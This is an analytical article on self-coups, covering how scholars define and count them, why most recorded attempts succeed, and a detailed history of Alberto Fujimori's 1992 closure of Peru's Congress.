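# Self-coups from Peru in 1992 to South Korea in 2024: why some succeed and others fail

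## What a self-coup is

A self-coup is a sudden, illegal act by a sitting leader against another branch of government, meant to keep or enlarge that leader's power. In the standard case, a president closes the legislature by decree and sends troops to hold the building. Political scientists also call it an *autogolpe*, from the Spanish *auto* ("self") and *golpe de estado* ("coup d'état").

The word is fairly recent. Wikipedia's *Self-coup* cites an early printed use in Edy Kaufman's 1979 book on Uruguay, where people had applied it to the events of 1972–73. It became common after President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992. The idea is much older. In 1639 the French writer Gabriel Naudé defined a coup d'état as an extraordinary act by a prince, outside the law, supposedly for the general good. *A Coup At the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) recounts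 that writers extended "coup d'état" to acts against a ruler only after the French Revolution.

Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019), in *Coup with Adjectives*, complain that "self-coup" sounds like an injury to oneself, when in fact the leader gains. They accept, however, that the term is here to stay. In Latin America, *autogolpe* also has an unrelated sense, a coup that a government fakes for its own benefit. Argentina's president Javier Milei and Bolivia's former president Evo Morales both used the word this way for the confused troop movements in La Paz in June 2024, according to the Buenos Aires Times.

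### The parts of the definition

The person who carries out a self-coup must already govern, whether as president or prime minister. This can be hard to establish because leaders do not always sign the order themselves. In late March 2017, two rulings by Venezuela's Supreme Court stripped the legislature of its powers, which some writers called a "judicial coup". Whether it was also a self-coup depends on whether President Nicolás Maduro was behind the rulings.

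Illegality is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A leader who closes a parliament usually cites some clause or ruling, and somebody has to judge the claim. Marsteintredet and Malamud consider press reports, the country's own constitutional court, international bodies and the researcher's own reading of the law, and find a problem with each. In Honduras in 2009, for instance, the Supreme Court declared the army's removal of President Manuel Zelaya lawful. A court that has taken sides can approve an illegal act, so a domestic ruling cannot settle the question alone. An illegal act can also be popular, and some people may think it justified. The political scientist Maxwell Cameron opposed Fujimori's self-coup, but he grants in UBC Blogs' *Retrospective reflections on the April 5, 1992, Autogolpe in Peru* that reasonable people can disagree about whether it was necessary.

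A self-coup must also be sudden. Bjørnskov and Rode require an ordinary coup attempt to take less than seven days. Writers on self-coups tend to use less precise terms such as "rapid", as Goldsmith (2024) does in *Power Grabs from the Top*, which introduces a database of self-coups.

The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who help maintain a dataset of coups called Colpus, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that over half of self-coup attempts in democracies target the legislature or the courts, and around 40% aim to undermine an election or keep its winner from taking office. Attempts to overturn an election can also target the legislature or commission that certifies the result.

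The leader's aim in a self-coup is to keep or gain power, but the immediate goal can be small. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) includes among its cases President Nayib Bukele's entry into El Salvador's Legislative Assembly with armed soldiers and police to get a loan approved.

A self-coup attempt requires a public, concrete act, such as a decree or a deployment of troops. Even an alarming plan does not count if no one acts on it.

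### What falls outside

Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and they exclude events in which the executive was never the target. An army officer who wants the presidency has to seize it, whereas a president who wants to get rid of the legislature already has the office, the budget and the formal right to give orders, and needs other people to keep obeying once the orders become illegal.

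A self-coup is one kind of incumbent takeover. Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* (2022) uses the term for any event in which a ruling executive, in a democracy or a dictatorship, significantly loosens the constraints on his or her own power. Many such leaders never break the law in a single identifiable act. They win an election, hold a loyal majority, and pass a series of laws that weaken judges, auditors or broadcasters. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this executive aggrandizement. It can leave a country in much the same place as a self-coup, but there is no single moment when a general or a judge could refuse to cooperate.

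Staying past a term limit is not always a self-coup. The usual definition of overstaying, from Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, is remaining in office longer than the maximum term that applied when the leader first took office. A leader can do that with parliament's votes and a court's consent, without attacking either institution.

A lawful state of emergency is the closest thing to a self-coup, because it also concentrates power and may put soldiers on the streets, but it is subject to legal limits. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* sets out the conditions in Article 77 of South Korea's constitution, which lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. The president must hold a cabinet meeting first, notify the National Assembly promptly, and lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demands it. A lawful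 emergency leaves in place the body that can end it, whereas President Yoon Suk Yeol's proclamation of December 2024 barred the Assembly from functioning.

### Where the definitions disagree

Cameron's definition, the narrowest, requires a president to close the legislature and the courts, suspend the constitution and rule by decree until a referendum and new elections approve broader executive power. It fits Peru in 1992 very well but few other cases. Later scholars have loosened it in different ways.

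Goldsmith defines a self-coup as a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting national leader, including a dictator, that weakens the institutions able to check him or her. Chin and Wright require a concrete, observable and illegal action against others in the regime, meant to keep the leader in office longer or gain power, and their published figures cover only democratically elected leaders. Pion-Berlin and colleagues add coercion, or the threat of it, as a core attribute. They also limit their close comparison to minimally democratic countries, reasonably arguing that closing a rubber-stamp parliament is a different kind of event. These choices greatly affect the totals. Goldsmith counts 147 events, Chin and Wright 46, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues 31.

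Fujimori's act is the model case for all of them. It would not be for Zhu (2024), or not for the same reason. In *Autocoups Redefined*, Zhu reserves "autocoup" for the illegitimate extension of a leader's time in office beyond the original mandate. A leader who seizes parliament's powers but leaves office on time has, in Zhu's terms, committed aggrandizement, not an autocoup. The argument has some force. An ordinary coup is about who holds office, so a self-coup should be too. An end date is also easier to check than "broader executive power" is to measure. And leaders rarely gather power in order to hand it to a successor; Fujimori himself went on to change the constitution and win re-election.

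But the definition oddly includes some cases and excludes others. Under Zhu's coding rules, any incumbent who wins more than 90% of the vote has staged an autocoup, and so has a president who installs a figurehead, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev in 2008. The rules would exclude Bukele's march into the Assembly, since his term was not at stake. They would probably also exclude any closure of a parliament by a president with years left to serve, at least until he tried to stay on. That is too late for a study of whether safeguards hold, because the army, the courts and the ministries have to decide how to respond on the day parliament is closed, when nobody knows whether the leader will leave on time.

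### Two borderline cases

Donald Trump lost the US presidential election of November 2020 and tried to stay in office. He pressed officials in Georgia and Arizona to undo their states' results and Vice President Mike Pence to set aside electoral votes. On 6 January 2021 he told a rally to march to the Capitol, where a crowd broke in and interrupted the count in Congress.

The scholars who call this a self-coup attempt disagree about which acts qualify. Chin and Wright apply the term to the pressure on local officials and on Pence. Pion-Berlin and colleagues apply it to the storming of the Capitol, which they argue Trump planned and instigated. Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba, two of the contributors to Powell and colleagues, classify the pressure as "constitutional hardball", the ruthless use of formally legal means, and place the assault in the same category as Fujimori's closure of Congress.

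Others reject the label. Singh answered no in *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup?* According to Smith and Borba, his reason was that Trump had made his calls to arms as a private citizen. *Why We Don't Call January 6 a Coup* (2023), on the coup scholar Jonathan Powell's website, warns against applying lessons from fundamentally different events. Both pieces are about the word "coup", but Erica De Bruin addressed the self-coup by name in Elite Daily's *Here's An Expert's Take On Whether The Capitol Riot Was Really A Coup*. She said that even a self-coup requires a credible threat of force, usually from the military or other security forces, and that Trump lacked the military leadership's support.

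De Bruin is right about the facts, but her rule that a leader without soldiers cannot attempt a self-coup excludes attempts that failed for lack of soldiers. This makes the army's importance true by definition. Pion-Berlin and colleagues do count President Abdurrahman Wahid's attempt in Indonesia in 2001, even though the armed forces refused to back it.

The case for including Trump is weaker because, unlike Wahid, he issued no decree. Pion-Berlin and colleagues concede that the closest he came to directly ordering the armed forces to act was telling the acting defence secretary to protect the demonstrators. Retired general Michael Flynn's idea of declaring martial law and rerunning the vote in swing states came up at a White House meeting in December 2020 but went no further, so it does not count as an attempt. The case for inclusion therefore rests on the link between the president and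 the crowd.

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a coup dataset that, unlike those of some researchers, includes coups by people outside government. It first classed the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol as an attempted "dissident coup". According to PolitiFact, the center said that clear evidence of executive branch involvement would make it an attempted auto-coup too. The notes to a later release of the dataset, in the Illinois Data Bank, list it as both. The attack counts as a failed self-coup only if one accepts that a president can carry out a self-coup through a crowd.

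Evo Morales's case is easier to classify, though the usual reasoning is shaky. Bolivia's constitution barred him from running again, and voters rejected changing it in a 2016 referendum, but in 2017 the constitutional court ruled that he could run anyway. Chin and Wright call this a possible blow to democracy but not a coup, because the procedure was constitutional.

Zhu codes extensions of this kind as autocoups however legal they look, on the principle that a legitimate change to term limits should apply only to later leaders. The African Union has moved some way in that direction. Its 2007 charter on democracy treats a constitutional amendment that infringes the principles of democratic change of government as an unconstitutional change of government. If the court's approval were the only reason to exclude Morales, the Honduran example would cast doubt on excluding him. A better reason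 is that he attacked no other branch. The court granted his request, and nobody closed it or the legislature, so his overstay was an incumbent takeover rather than a self-coup.

### Veto points and the test of success

A president who orders something illegal cannot count on the law to enforce it. Pion-Berlin and colleagues note that presidents may have no coercive means of their own, and that courts and congresses will not comply voluntarily, so a self-coup needs co-conspirators. A veto point is any person or body whose refusal can stop the seizure of power. Examples include army commanders, a parliament that can vote down an emergency decree, and a ministry that has to issue the orders or release the money. Some refusals work alone, while others depend on somebody else to honour them, as when a court strikes down a decree and the police must choose whom to obey. Street protesters are generally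 not veto points, though they may change the minds of people who are.

Published rules for deciding whether a self-coup has succeeded can be hard to apply consistently. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe a failed attempt as one that opponents quickly rebuff and after which the president loses office. Yet they class El Salvador in 2020 as a failure, even though Bukele stayed in office. A workable test is whether, a month after the act, the leader still rules and the targeted body is still closed or powerless. Bukele's attempt fails this test because, although he still ruled, the Assembly had resumed its normal duties.

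Waiting a month to judge a self-coup gives armies, courts and foreign governments time to choose sides, while keeping events years later from affecting the verdict. Juan María Bordaberry dissolved Uruguay's parliament with the army's help in 1973, and this counts as a success even though the army forced him out in 1976. The test doesn't properly account for leaders who want one concession, get it within days and let the legislature reopen.

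### The main cases

| Country | Date | Leader | Body attacked | Outcome after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | September 1972 | Ferdinand Marcos | Congress | Succeeded |
| South Korea | October 1972 | Park Chung-hee | National Assembly | Succeeded |
| Uruguay | 27 June 1973 | Juan María Bordaberry | Parliament | Succeeded |
| Peru | 5 April 1992 | Alberto Fujimori | Congress and courts | Succeeded |
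| Guatemala | 25 May 1993 | Jorge Serrano | Congress and high courts | Failed |
| Indonesia | July 2001 | Abdurrahman Wahid | Parliament | Failed |
| Ecuador | 2005 | Lucio Gutiérrez | Supreme Court | Failed |
| The Gambia | January 2017 | Yahya Jammeh | Transfer of power to the election's winner | Failed |
| El Salvador | February 2020 | Nayib Bukele | Legislative Assembly | Failed |
| United States | 6 January 2021 | Donald Trump | Congress, during the electoral count | Failed (label disputed) |
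| Tunisia | July 2021 | Kais Saied | Parliament | Succeeded |
| Peru | 7 December 2022 | Pedro Castillo | Congress | Failed |
| South Korea | 3 December 2024 | Yoon Suk Yeol | National Assembly and National Election Commission | Failed |

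## How many self-coups there have been and how often they succeed

The main datasets of self-coups since the Second World War contain between 46 and 147 events, and counts of the wider class of incumbent takeovers reach almost 500. Most of the difference comes from how each dataset defines its events. The two research projects that give a success rate both find that about four attempts in five succeed.

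### How researchers built the lists

Powell and Thyne's standard dataset on coups does not cover self-coups, because its definition of a coup excludes presidents who close parliament and remain in office. Anyone counting self-coups has to build a separate list, usually by searching through other people's lists.

The broadest count is in Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers*. They merged 11 datasets with their own research and found 495 takeovers, in both democracies and dictatorships, by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. They also estimate when each takeover began and how long it lasted. Their definition requires a significant loosening of the constraints on the leader, which failed attempts do not normally achieve, so the 495 cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

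Goldsmith used eight datasets and original research to identify 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, recording the perpetrator, target, date and method of each. Goldsmith also lists 90 near-misses that did not fully meet the criteria, which is 38% of the 237 candidates. A scholar with slightly looser criteria could therefore add dozens of self-coups from the same evidence.

In Asia Times, Chin and Wright counted 46 self-coups by elected leaders from 1945 to December 2024, including Yoon's.

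In the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), Zhu Qi applied the definition from *Autocoups Redefined*, also by Qi, to the whole post-war period. Qi started with Baturo and Tolstrup's 279 leaders and dropped 229 who had gathered power without trying to stay in office longer. Adding 33 new cases from databases of national leaders and news reports to the remaining 50 gave 83 autocoups in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. Qi counts Fujimori's constitutional change of 1993, which let him run again, but not his closing of Congress the year before.

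The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records every kind of coup, including self-coups. Its current version, from February 2026, lists 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Its researchers require at least two sources for each event.

| List | Period | What it counts | Events | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Incumbent takeovers* | 1918–2019 | Takeovers in any regime | 495 | – |
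| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Self-coups in any regime | 147 | – |
| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | 1945–2024 | Self-coups by elected leaders | 46 | More than 4 in 5 |
| Qi | 1945–2023 | Leaders overstaying their mandate | 83 | 64 |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | Coups of every type | 1,161 | 472 |

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* grew from 1,000 events to 1,161 in two years. According to its version notes, 113 of the additions came from re-reading other scholars' material. Of these, 66 were events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from Colpus, Chin and Wright's dataset. The net additions were 29 realized coups, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies, the share of coups that succeeded fell from 56% to 54%. The change is small, but it suggests that failures are easier to overlook than successes, and the same is probably true of self-coups.

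### Targets, methods and trend

In at least 24 of 46 cases, the leader attacked the legislature or the courts, and in about 18 the leader went after an election or its winner. The few other leaders moved against other members of the regime or a nominal head of state. These counts are calculated from the shares Chin and Wright give for each target.

Only about a quarter of the leaders, 11 or 12, declared an emergency. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common. About one in five leaders suspended or annulled the constitution, and relatively few tried to escape a term limit. A safeguard that applies only to declared emergencies, such as parliament's right to lift martial law, would therefore not have applied in roughly three out of four attempts.

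Qi sorts cases by method. The most common, legalising a re-election that the rules had barred, worked in 26 of 37 attempts. All 28 attempts using five other methods succeeded: removing term limits altogether, declaring oneself leader for life, delaying elections, cancelling them and installing a figurehead. Qi notes that these are among the most flagrant breaches and infers that control over the security forces, courts and legislature decides the outcome, regardless of the law. That seems right, but it also means that the leaders who used these methods already had such control, so their perfect record doesn't show that flagrant methods work better.

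Qi's three leaders who refused to accept an election defeat all failed. Chin and Wright's figures seem to conflict with this. If around 18 elected leaders attacked elections and no more than nine self-coups of any kind failed, at least half of those 18 must have succeeded. The difference is probably due to timing, since Chin and Wright include interference before anyone has won, whereas Qi's three leaders had already lost. Three cases prove little, but they fit the idea that officials find it harder to help a leader once there is a declared winner to obey.

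Self-coup attempts by elected leaders have become more frequent. According to Chin and Wright, a third of them came in the past decade. That is about 15, compared with about six if the attempts had been spread evenly since 1945. They also find that since the Soviet Union fell, self-coups have overtaken ordinary coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown. They suggest that this is because the norm that democracies punish coup leaders has weakened and politics built around individual leaders has spread worldwide, but they say the question needs more research.

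Far more countries have elected leaders now than in 1950, so more people are in a position to attempt a self-coup, which could explain part of the rise. Unlike a raw count, a rate per year of elected government would show whether elected leaders have also become more likely to attempt one. Qi finds that autocoup attempts are significantly more likely in presidential democracies and in regimes that revolve around one person than in regimes run by a dominant party.

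### What "more than four in five" means

If more than four in five of the 46 attempts succeeded, at least 37 succeeded and at most nine failed. Chin and Wright also put the success rate at "around 80%", so probably eight or nine failed.

The list includes very few failed self-coups. The article mentions five: Dumarsais Estimé in Haiti in 1950, Joaquín Balaguer in the Dominican Republic in 1994, Trump, Castillo and Yoon. Serrano in Guatemala, Wahid in Indonesia and Gutiérrez in Ecuador bring the total to eight. Either almost no other elected leader has tried and failed in eight decades, or the list omits some failures.

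Chin and Wright almost certainly do not count Bukele's 2020 march into the Salvadoran legislature as a failed self-coup. They report that Balaguer was the only leader who stayed in office for more than a year and finished his term after a self-coup failed, but Bukele did both. They must have left the episode out or judged it differently from Pion-Berlin and colleagues, who call it a failure.

With so few failures, single decisions move the rate. Starting from 37 successes in 46 attempts:

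| Change to the list | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 46 | 80.4% |
| Drop Trump | 37 | 45 | 82.2% |
| Add Morales's court-approved run as a success | 38 | 47 | 80.9% |
| Add Bukele in 2020 as a failure | 37 | 47 | 78.7% |
| Add five overlooked failures | 37 | 51 | 72.5% |
| Add ten overlooked failures | 37 | 56 | 66.1% |

One more failure would make "more than four in five" false, but it would take 28 more to bring the success rate down to 50%. The finding that most recorded attempts succeed is therefore much more robust than the exact figure.

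Chance adds further uncertainty. If every attempt had the same probability of success and the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval for that probability, a standard method for small samples, would run from 67% to 89%. Neither assumption is really true, since Haiti in 1950 and South Korea in 2024 had little in common, and leaders watch what happens to one another.

The number of successes also depends on when success is judged. Qi writes that Sukarno's attempt to become Indonesia's president for life in 1963 ultimately failed, yet counts all seven leader-for-life attempts as successes. Sukarno got the title but lost power a few years later, so his attempt would count as a success if judged after a month but not after five years.

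### The claim that only 12 of 148 succeeded

Rupert Cocke gave a different figure in his newsletter, Sharpen Your Axe, in early 2023. Citing Wikipedia, he wrote that leaders had attempted some 148 self-coups between 1946 and 2022 and that only 12 (8.1%) had succeeded. He concluded that the institutions protecting countries from such leaders tend to be too strong for them.

In March 2022, the Wikipedia article on self-coups gave an estimate of 148 attempts from 1946 to 2020, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies, and credited it to a Washington Post report of January 2021. The article did not give the number of successes. It listed 21 "notable" self-coups, starting with Gustav III of Sweden in 1772, of which ten took place after 1946. A separate list had four failed attempts.

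The 12 is probably a count of the post-war entries on a slightly later version of that list. If so, Cocke divided a handful of famous examples by an estimate of all attempts, which counted any success that editors had not thought notable enough to list as a failure. His newsletter also says that Wikipedia lists 21 successful self-coups, which supports this explanation.

Differences in definition cannot justify the figure. The list of 148 attempts covers dictatorships as well as democracies, so it should contain more successes than a list restricted to elected leaders. It has only 12, while Chin and Wright's restricted list has at least 37. Even if all 12 had occurred in democracies, they would be only 32% of the 38 attempts there.

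Goldsmith's count of 147 self-coups is only weak support for the count of 148, because the two cover different years and may include quite different events. Goldsmith complains that scholars disagree even on where and when self-coups have happened.

### Leaders choose when to try

Chin and Wright point out that a president who attempts a self-coup presumably expects it to work. Because leaders don't attempt self-coups at random, the 80% success rate is not a reliable measure of how well parliaments, courts and armies can stop them.

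A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 leaders would all like to close parliament. Their chances of success are spread evenly from zero to 100%, and each leader knows his own. Failure may mean prison, so a leader would lose one and a half times as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding. On average, he gains by trying only if his chance is above 60%. Forty leaders try, with an average chance of 80%, and 32 succeed. The success rate among attempts is therefore 80%, although the average chance across all 100 leaders is 50%.

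If stronger safeguards cut every leader's chance of success by a fifth, only 25 leaders would still find a self-coup worth trying, and 17 or 18 of them would succeed. The safeguards would prevent almost half the seizures of power, but the success rate would drop only from 80% to 70%.

Harsher punishment can raise the success rate while reducing the number of self-coups. With the original chances, if failure hurts a leader four times as much as success helps, leaders try only when their chance of success is above 80%. Twenty try and 18 succeed, so the success rate rises to 90% even though leaders close far fewer parliaments. A country that reliably jails failed self-coup leaders could therefore have a worse-looking record than one that lets them retire.

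Some self-coups fail because leaders misjudge their chances. Yoon seems to have acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual.

The 80% success rate for self-coups is also hard to compare with the roughly 50% rate for ordinary coups, because the first covers presidents in democracies and the second mostly covers plotters against dictators. Chin and Wright's 46 leaders had all won elections, while Timoneda notes that nearly three-quarters of coup attempts take place in dictatorships.

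Incumbents surely have some real advantage. Qi points to their access to state resources and their influence over judges, legislators and the security services. Qi adds that autocoups tend to unfold gradually and look legal. But a gradual pace and a legal appearance can't explain the figure from Chin and Wright, who count only illegal acts and leave out changes that follow constitutional procedure.

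Abandoned plans for self-coups are the hardest to detect, because a general's private refusal leaves no decree and no troops on the street. The Cline Center first recorded an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022, when Jair Bolsonaro was still president after losing re-election, but later reclassified it as a conspiracy. That removes it from any success rate based on attempts. Such rates leave out any case in which commanders or ministers talked a president out of seizing power, even though the safeguard worked.

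Good evidence about planning is also rare. The Cline Center (2022) needed three statements to settle its classification of the Capitol attack because evidence on two of its five criteria was ambiguous at first. The last statement drew on sworn testimony to a congressional committee. After a successful self-coup, the leader can usually prevent such an inquiry.

The success rate does support the narrower conclusion that once an elected leader has acted in public, the attempt is more likely to succeed than fail, so other institutions should not assume that it will collapse by itself. The rate leaves out attempts that never happened because of safeguards, which are the main evidence of how strong those safeguards are. Chin and Wright observe that self-coups are rare in long-established democracies. Eight or nine failures are too few to test statistically which obstacle stopped them, so the evidence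 on that has to come from individual cases.

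## Peru 1992: Fujimori closes Congress

President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992 with the army's support. He ruled by decree until voters elected a new assembly that November, and he stayed in power for more than eight years after the coup. He faced almost no obstacles on the day, for reasons that go back to the months after his election in 1990.

### A president without a majority

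Fujimori was a little-known former university rector when he beat the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa in a presidential run-off in June 1990. His party, Cambio 90, existed mainly to get him elected. It won 46 of the 242 seats in Congress, according to Pérez Crespo's *Democracia autoritaria* (2010). Vargas Llosa's alliance and APRA, the party of the outgoing president Alan García, won 153 between them.

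Prices in Peru rose by about 7,650% in 1990. The Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, had been at war with the state since 1980, and estimates of the territory it controlled ran from 25% to 40% of the country, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994). A commission led by Senator Enrique Bernales counted 3,452 political killings in 1990 and 3,180 in 1991. It attributed 1,395 of the 1991 killings to the security forces and 1,314 to the Shining Path.

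Fujimori had campaigned against Vargas Llosa's free-market programme but adopted much of it in office. Congress mostly cooperated. According to Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*, the right-wing parties supported much of the legislation, and APRA at first traded votes for limits on a corruption investigation into García. In June 1991 Congress gave Fujimori 150 days to legislate by decree on jobs, private investment and "pacification" (the fight against the insurgents).

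Fujimori used his decree power heavily. Pérez Crespo counts 126 decrees in November 1991, about 40 of them on pacification. One allowed troops into universities with a commander's permission. Another set prison terms for revealing information about the intelligence service. Fujimori also wanted special military courts for terrorism suspects and a rule barring civilian courts from trying soldiers for human rights abuses.

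Congress could amend or reject the decrees, and the dispute ran into early 1992. Mauceri writes that Congress had overturned most of the security decrees by early February. *Peru's Fujimori*, a May 1992 opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that Congress overturned four and modified 12, which would be well under half. On either count, Congress was mainly resisting new powers for the army. Mauceri (1997) points out in *Return of the caudillo* that it had passed almost all of Fujimori's other legislation.

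### Montesinos and the army command

Fujimori had few allies in Congress, but he began cultivating the army before he took office. He lived in an army officers' club in the weeks between his election and his inauguration. His link to the armed forces was Vladimiro Montesinos, a former captain whom the army had discharged in 1976 after accusations that he sold military secrets. Montesinos then became a lawyer whose clients included drug traffickers. During the 1990 campaign he defended Fujimori against allegations of real-estate fraud.

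The Christian Science Monitor describes Montesinos as deputy director of the National Intelligence Service and probably a key architect of the self-coup. Mauceri, however, writes that Montesinos held no formal position but attended every meeting on defence. His influence seems to have depended little on any official title.

Fujimori used his normal powers as president to reshape the military command, retiring hostile officers, including the head of the navy, and promoting sympathetic ones. During 1991 the changes added to rumours of a self-coup, which the government denied.

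In early 1992 General Nicolás de Bari Hermoza became head of the Joint Command, the top post in the armed forces. In his inaugural speech he said that the military as an institution endorsed every one of Fujimori's decrees, although the constitution barred officers from taking such political positions. A few members of Congress suggested summoning him to explain himself, but little else happened. After letting him side openly with the president against it, Congress had little reason to expect him to refuse an illegal order about three months later.

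### The night of 5 April

On the night of Sunday 5 April, Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, suspending the constitution and reorganising the courts. He accused Congress of obstructing economic reform and the campaign against terrorism and drug trafficking, and called the judiciary corrupt.

Fujimori made little effort to justify closing Congress legally. Under the 1979 constitution, a president could not dissolve the Chamber of Deputies during a state of emergency and could not dissolve the Senate at all. Pérez Crespo notes that Fujimori justified his decision by citing the exceptional situation and did not claim to be using the constitution's emergency powers.

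The army sent tanks through the streets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff announced that the military and police gave the president "their most decided support", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's President Suspends Constitution and Congress*. Soldiers took up positions at newspapers and radio stations. They closed one station, Antena 1, after it broadcast a call for civil disobedience, and briefly occupied the offices of the magazine *Caretas*. The authorities detained 21 journalists and held them incommunicado for several days, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1993* (1993).

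The arrests removed the people most able to organise resistance. The presidents of both chambers spent about two weeks under house arrest. Troops surrounded García's house, but he was either away or hiding. The police beat a senator who tried to attend a protest meeting. Members of the opposition proclaimed Vice President Máximo San Román the lawful president, but the army did not recognise him.

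### Rule by decree and a new constitution

The courts might have ruled against the closure, but Fujimori soon replaced many of the judges. He fired 13 members of the Supreme Court, the chief public prosecutor and more than 100 other judges and prosecutors, and issued laws that stopped them from appealing. One of the dismissed judges had accepted a petition for the release of three jailed police generals, and two others had accepted petitions from colleagues protesting their own dismissal. Fujimori had promised to remove corrupt judges, but Human Rights Watch concluded that the dismissals were arbitrary or political.

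After closing Congress, Fujimori restored the security decrees it had rejected. A decree of 5 May defined terrorism so loosely that it covered anyone who "provokes anxiety" by any means, and it set up trials before anonymous judges. In August he sent treason cases to secret military courts.

Fujimori at first planned to govern without Congress until the next scheduled election in 1995, with occasional plebiscites. Under pressure from the United States and the Organization of American States, he agreed to hold elections for a constituent congress, a single chamber of 80 members that would write a new constitution. He set the rules himself, including one that barred the new body from overturning anything the executive had done since 5 April. Peru's largest parties boycotted the vote on 22 November, and Fujimori's coalition won a slim majority.

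Nine days before the election, the government uncovered a plot by retired and serving officers to remove Fujimori and restore the 1979 constitution. Mauceri traces this unrest to officers' resentment of the high command's close ties with the president. The plot came seven months after Fujimori closed Congress, too late to protect it, and the commanders he had chosen stayed loyal.

The 1993 constitution replaced a two-chamber Congress of 240 elected members with a single chamber of 120, which the president could dissolve. It gave him more control over the courts, allowed him to run for a second consecutive term, and kept the decrees that the old Congress had rejected. Voters approved it in October 1993 with 52% of the vote.

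### Why he did it

In Mauceri's account, the army, free-market officials, business leaders and foreign lenders formed a coalition around Fujimori after his election. They all wanted a stronger state, both to defeat the Shining Path and to push through economic reform. Mauceri interprets the self-coup as this coalition's response when Congress began to resist.

The coalition explanation fits the army well, because the army was losing the war, a Peruvian general earned a quarter of what a Chilean one did, and Congress had just refused the army new powers. It fits the lenders badly, since the United States led creditors in suspending aid after the self-coup, which surprised Peruvian officials. Business associations supported Fujimori in public, but heavy withdrawals from the banks suggested that many people were nervous. Mauceri also acknowledges that other Latin American governments were carrying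 out similar reforms without closing their legislatures. The coalition therefore explains why the army obeyed Fujimori much better than it explains why economic reform required a self-coup. In his 1997 article, Mauceri wrote that the precise reasons "remain unclear".

In *Fujimori's Coup and the Breakdown of Democracy in Latin America*, Kenney puts most weight on institutions, above all the president's lack of a majority in Congress. What Fujimori did later supports this. He used soldiers against Congress in 1992, when he didn't control it, but after 1995 his party held an absolute majority and dismantled the remaining checks on him by passing laws. *The Permanent Coup* (2005) describes this as a steady gutting of the constitution that needed no tanks.

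But many presidents govern without a majority and never close the legislature, and Fujimori got most of what he wanted from Congress for more than a year. His lack of a majority gave him reason to fear Congress, and the fight over the decrees made the threat more immediate. García was also trying to lead the opposition to the reforms, which made Congress less likely to keep cooperating.

It is unclear whether Fujimori and his adviser had planned the self-coup since 1990 or decided on it as events unfolded. In *Why the Self-Coup?*, Kenney (2024) finds that the evidence cannot confirm an early plan, but argues that a rational president in Fujimori's position could have foreseen in 1990 that he would want to dissolve the lower house before 1995 and that the constitution's procedure for doing so was useless. Kenney also finds that both sides broke constitutional limits as the conflict grew.

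Fujimori most likely secured the army early, for several reasons, and decided to use it against Congress only after the fight over the decrees. His early purge of commanders looks like preparation, but any president facing an insurgency and a demoralised army might want loyal generals. He also spent 1991 bargaining with parties and asking Congress for decree powers, which would have been a roundabout route if he had already decided to close it. Whether or not he had planned it from the start, by early 1992 he could close Congress whenever he chose.

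A planned congressional inquiry may explain the timing. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article reports that Congress was about to investigate Fujimori's brother and sister-in-law over suspected misuse of foreign donations for the poor, and calls this "perhaps the last straw". It is a single article and offers no evidence of what Fujimori was thinking. Closing Congress removed the threat, and he may well have welcomed that. But a family scandal would not explain why he also purged the courts, or why the generals went along with him.

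Peru's emergency was real, but Fujimori's claim that it left him no choice but to close Congress is weak. Inflation had already dropped to about 139% in 1991, while Congress was open. On 12 September 1992 the police captured Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path, and political killings fell by almost half the following year. Human Rights Watch attributes the arrest to patient work by a specialist police unit and finds that the new restrictions on rights played no part in it.

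Some scholars were more sympathetic. Cameron (1998), in *Presidential Coups d'État and Regime Change*, quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington's reply to the US secretary of state, James Baker, who had said that nobody can save democracy by destroying it. Huntington said that perhaps Fujimori had done just that. The argument needs evidence that Peru's democracy would have collapsed if Congress had stayed open, but the fall in inflation and the capture of Guzmán both suggest it would not have.

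### What the polls measured

Peruvians approved of the self-coup by a wide margin, but the published figures vary. Mauceri cites a New York Times report of 9 April 1992 for approval of up to 75%. Wikipedia's *1992 Peruvian coup d'état* gives 85% and names no pollster. The Peruvian polling firm Apoyo asked separate questions, and its results explain most of the difference. Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022) reports the earliest of these results, and Pérez Crespo gives the rest.

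| Apoyo poll | Area | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days after the self-coup | Lima | Approve of dissolving Congress | 71% |
| Two days after the self-coup | Lima | Approve of restructuring the courts | 89% |
| Report of 11 April 1992 | National | Approve of dissolving Congress | 80% |
| Report of 11 April 1992 | National | Approve of Fujimori as head of state | 79% |
| Report of 11 April 1992 | Lima | Disagree with making San Román president | 60% |
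| April 1992 | Lima | Call the new regime democratic | 51% |
| April 1992 | Lima | Call the new regime dictatorial | 33% |

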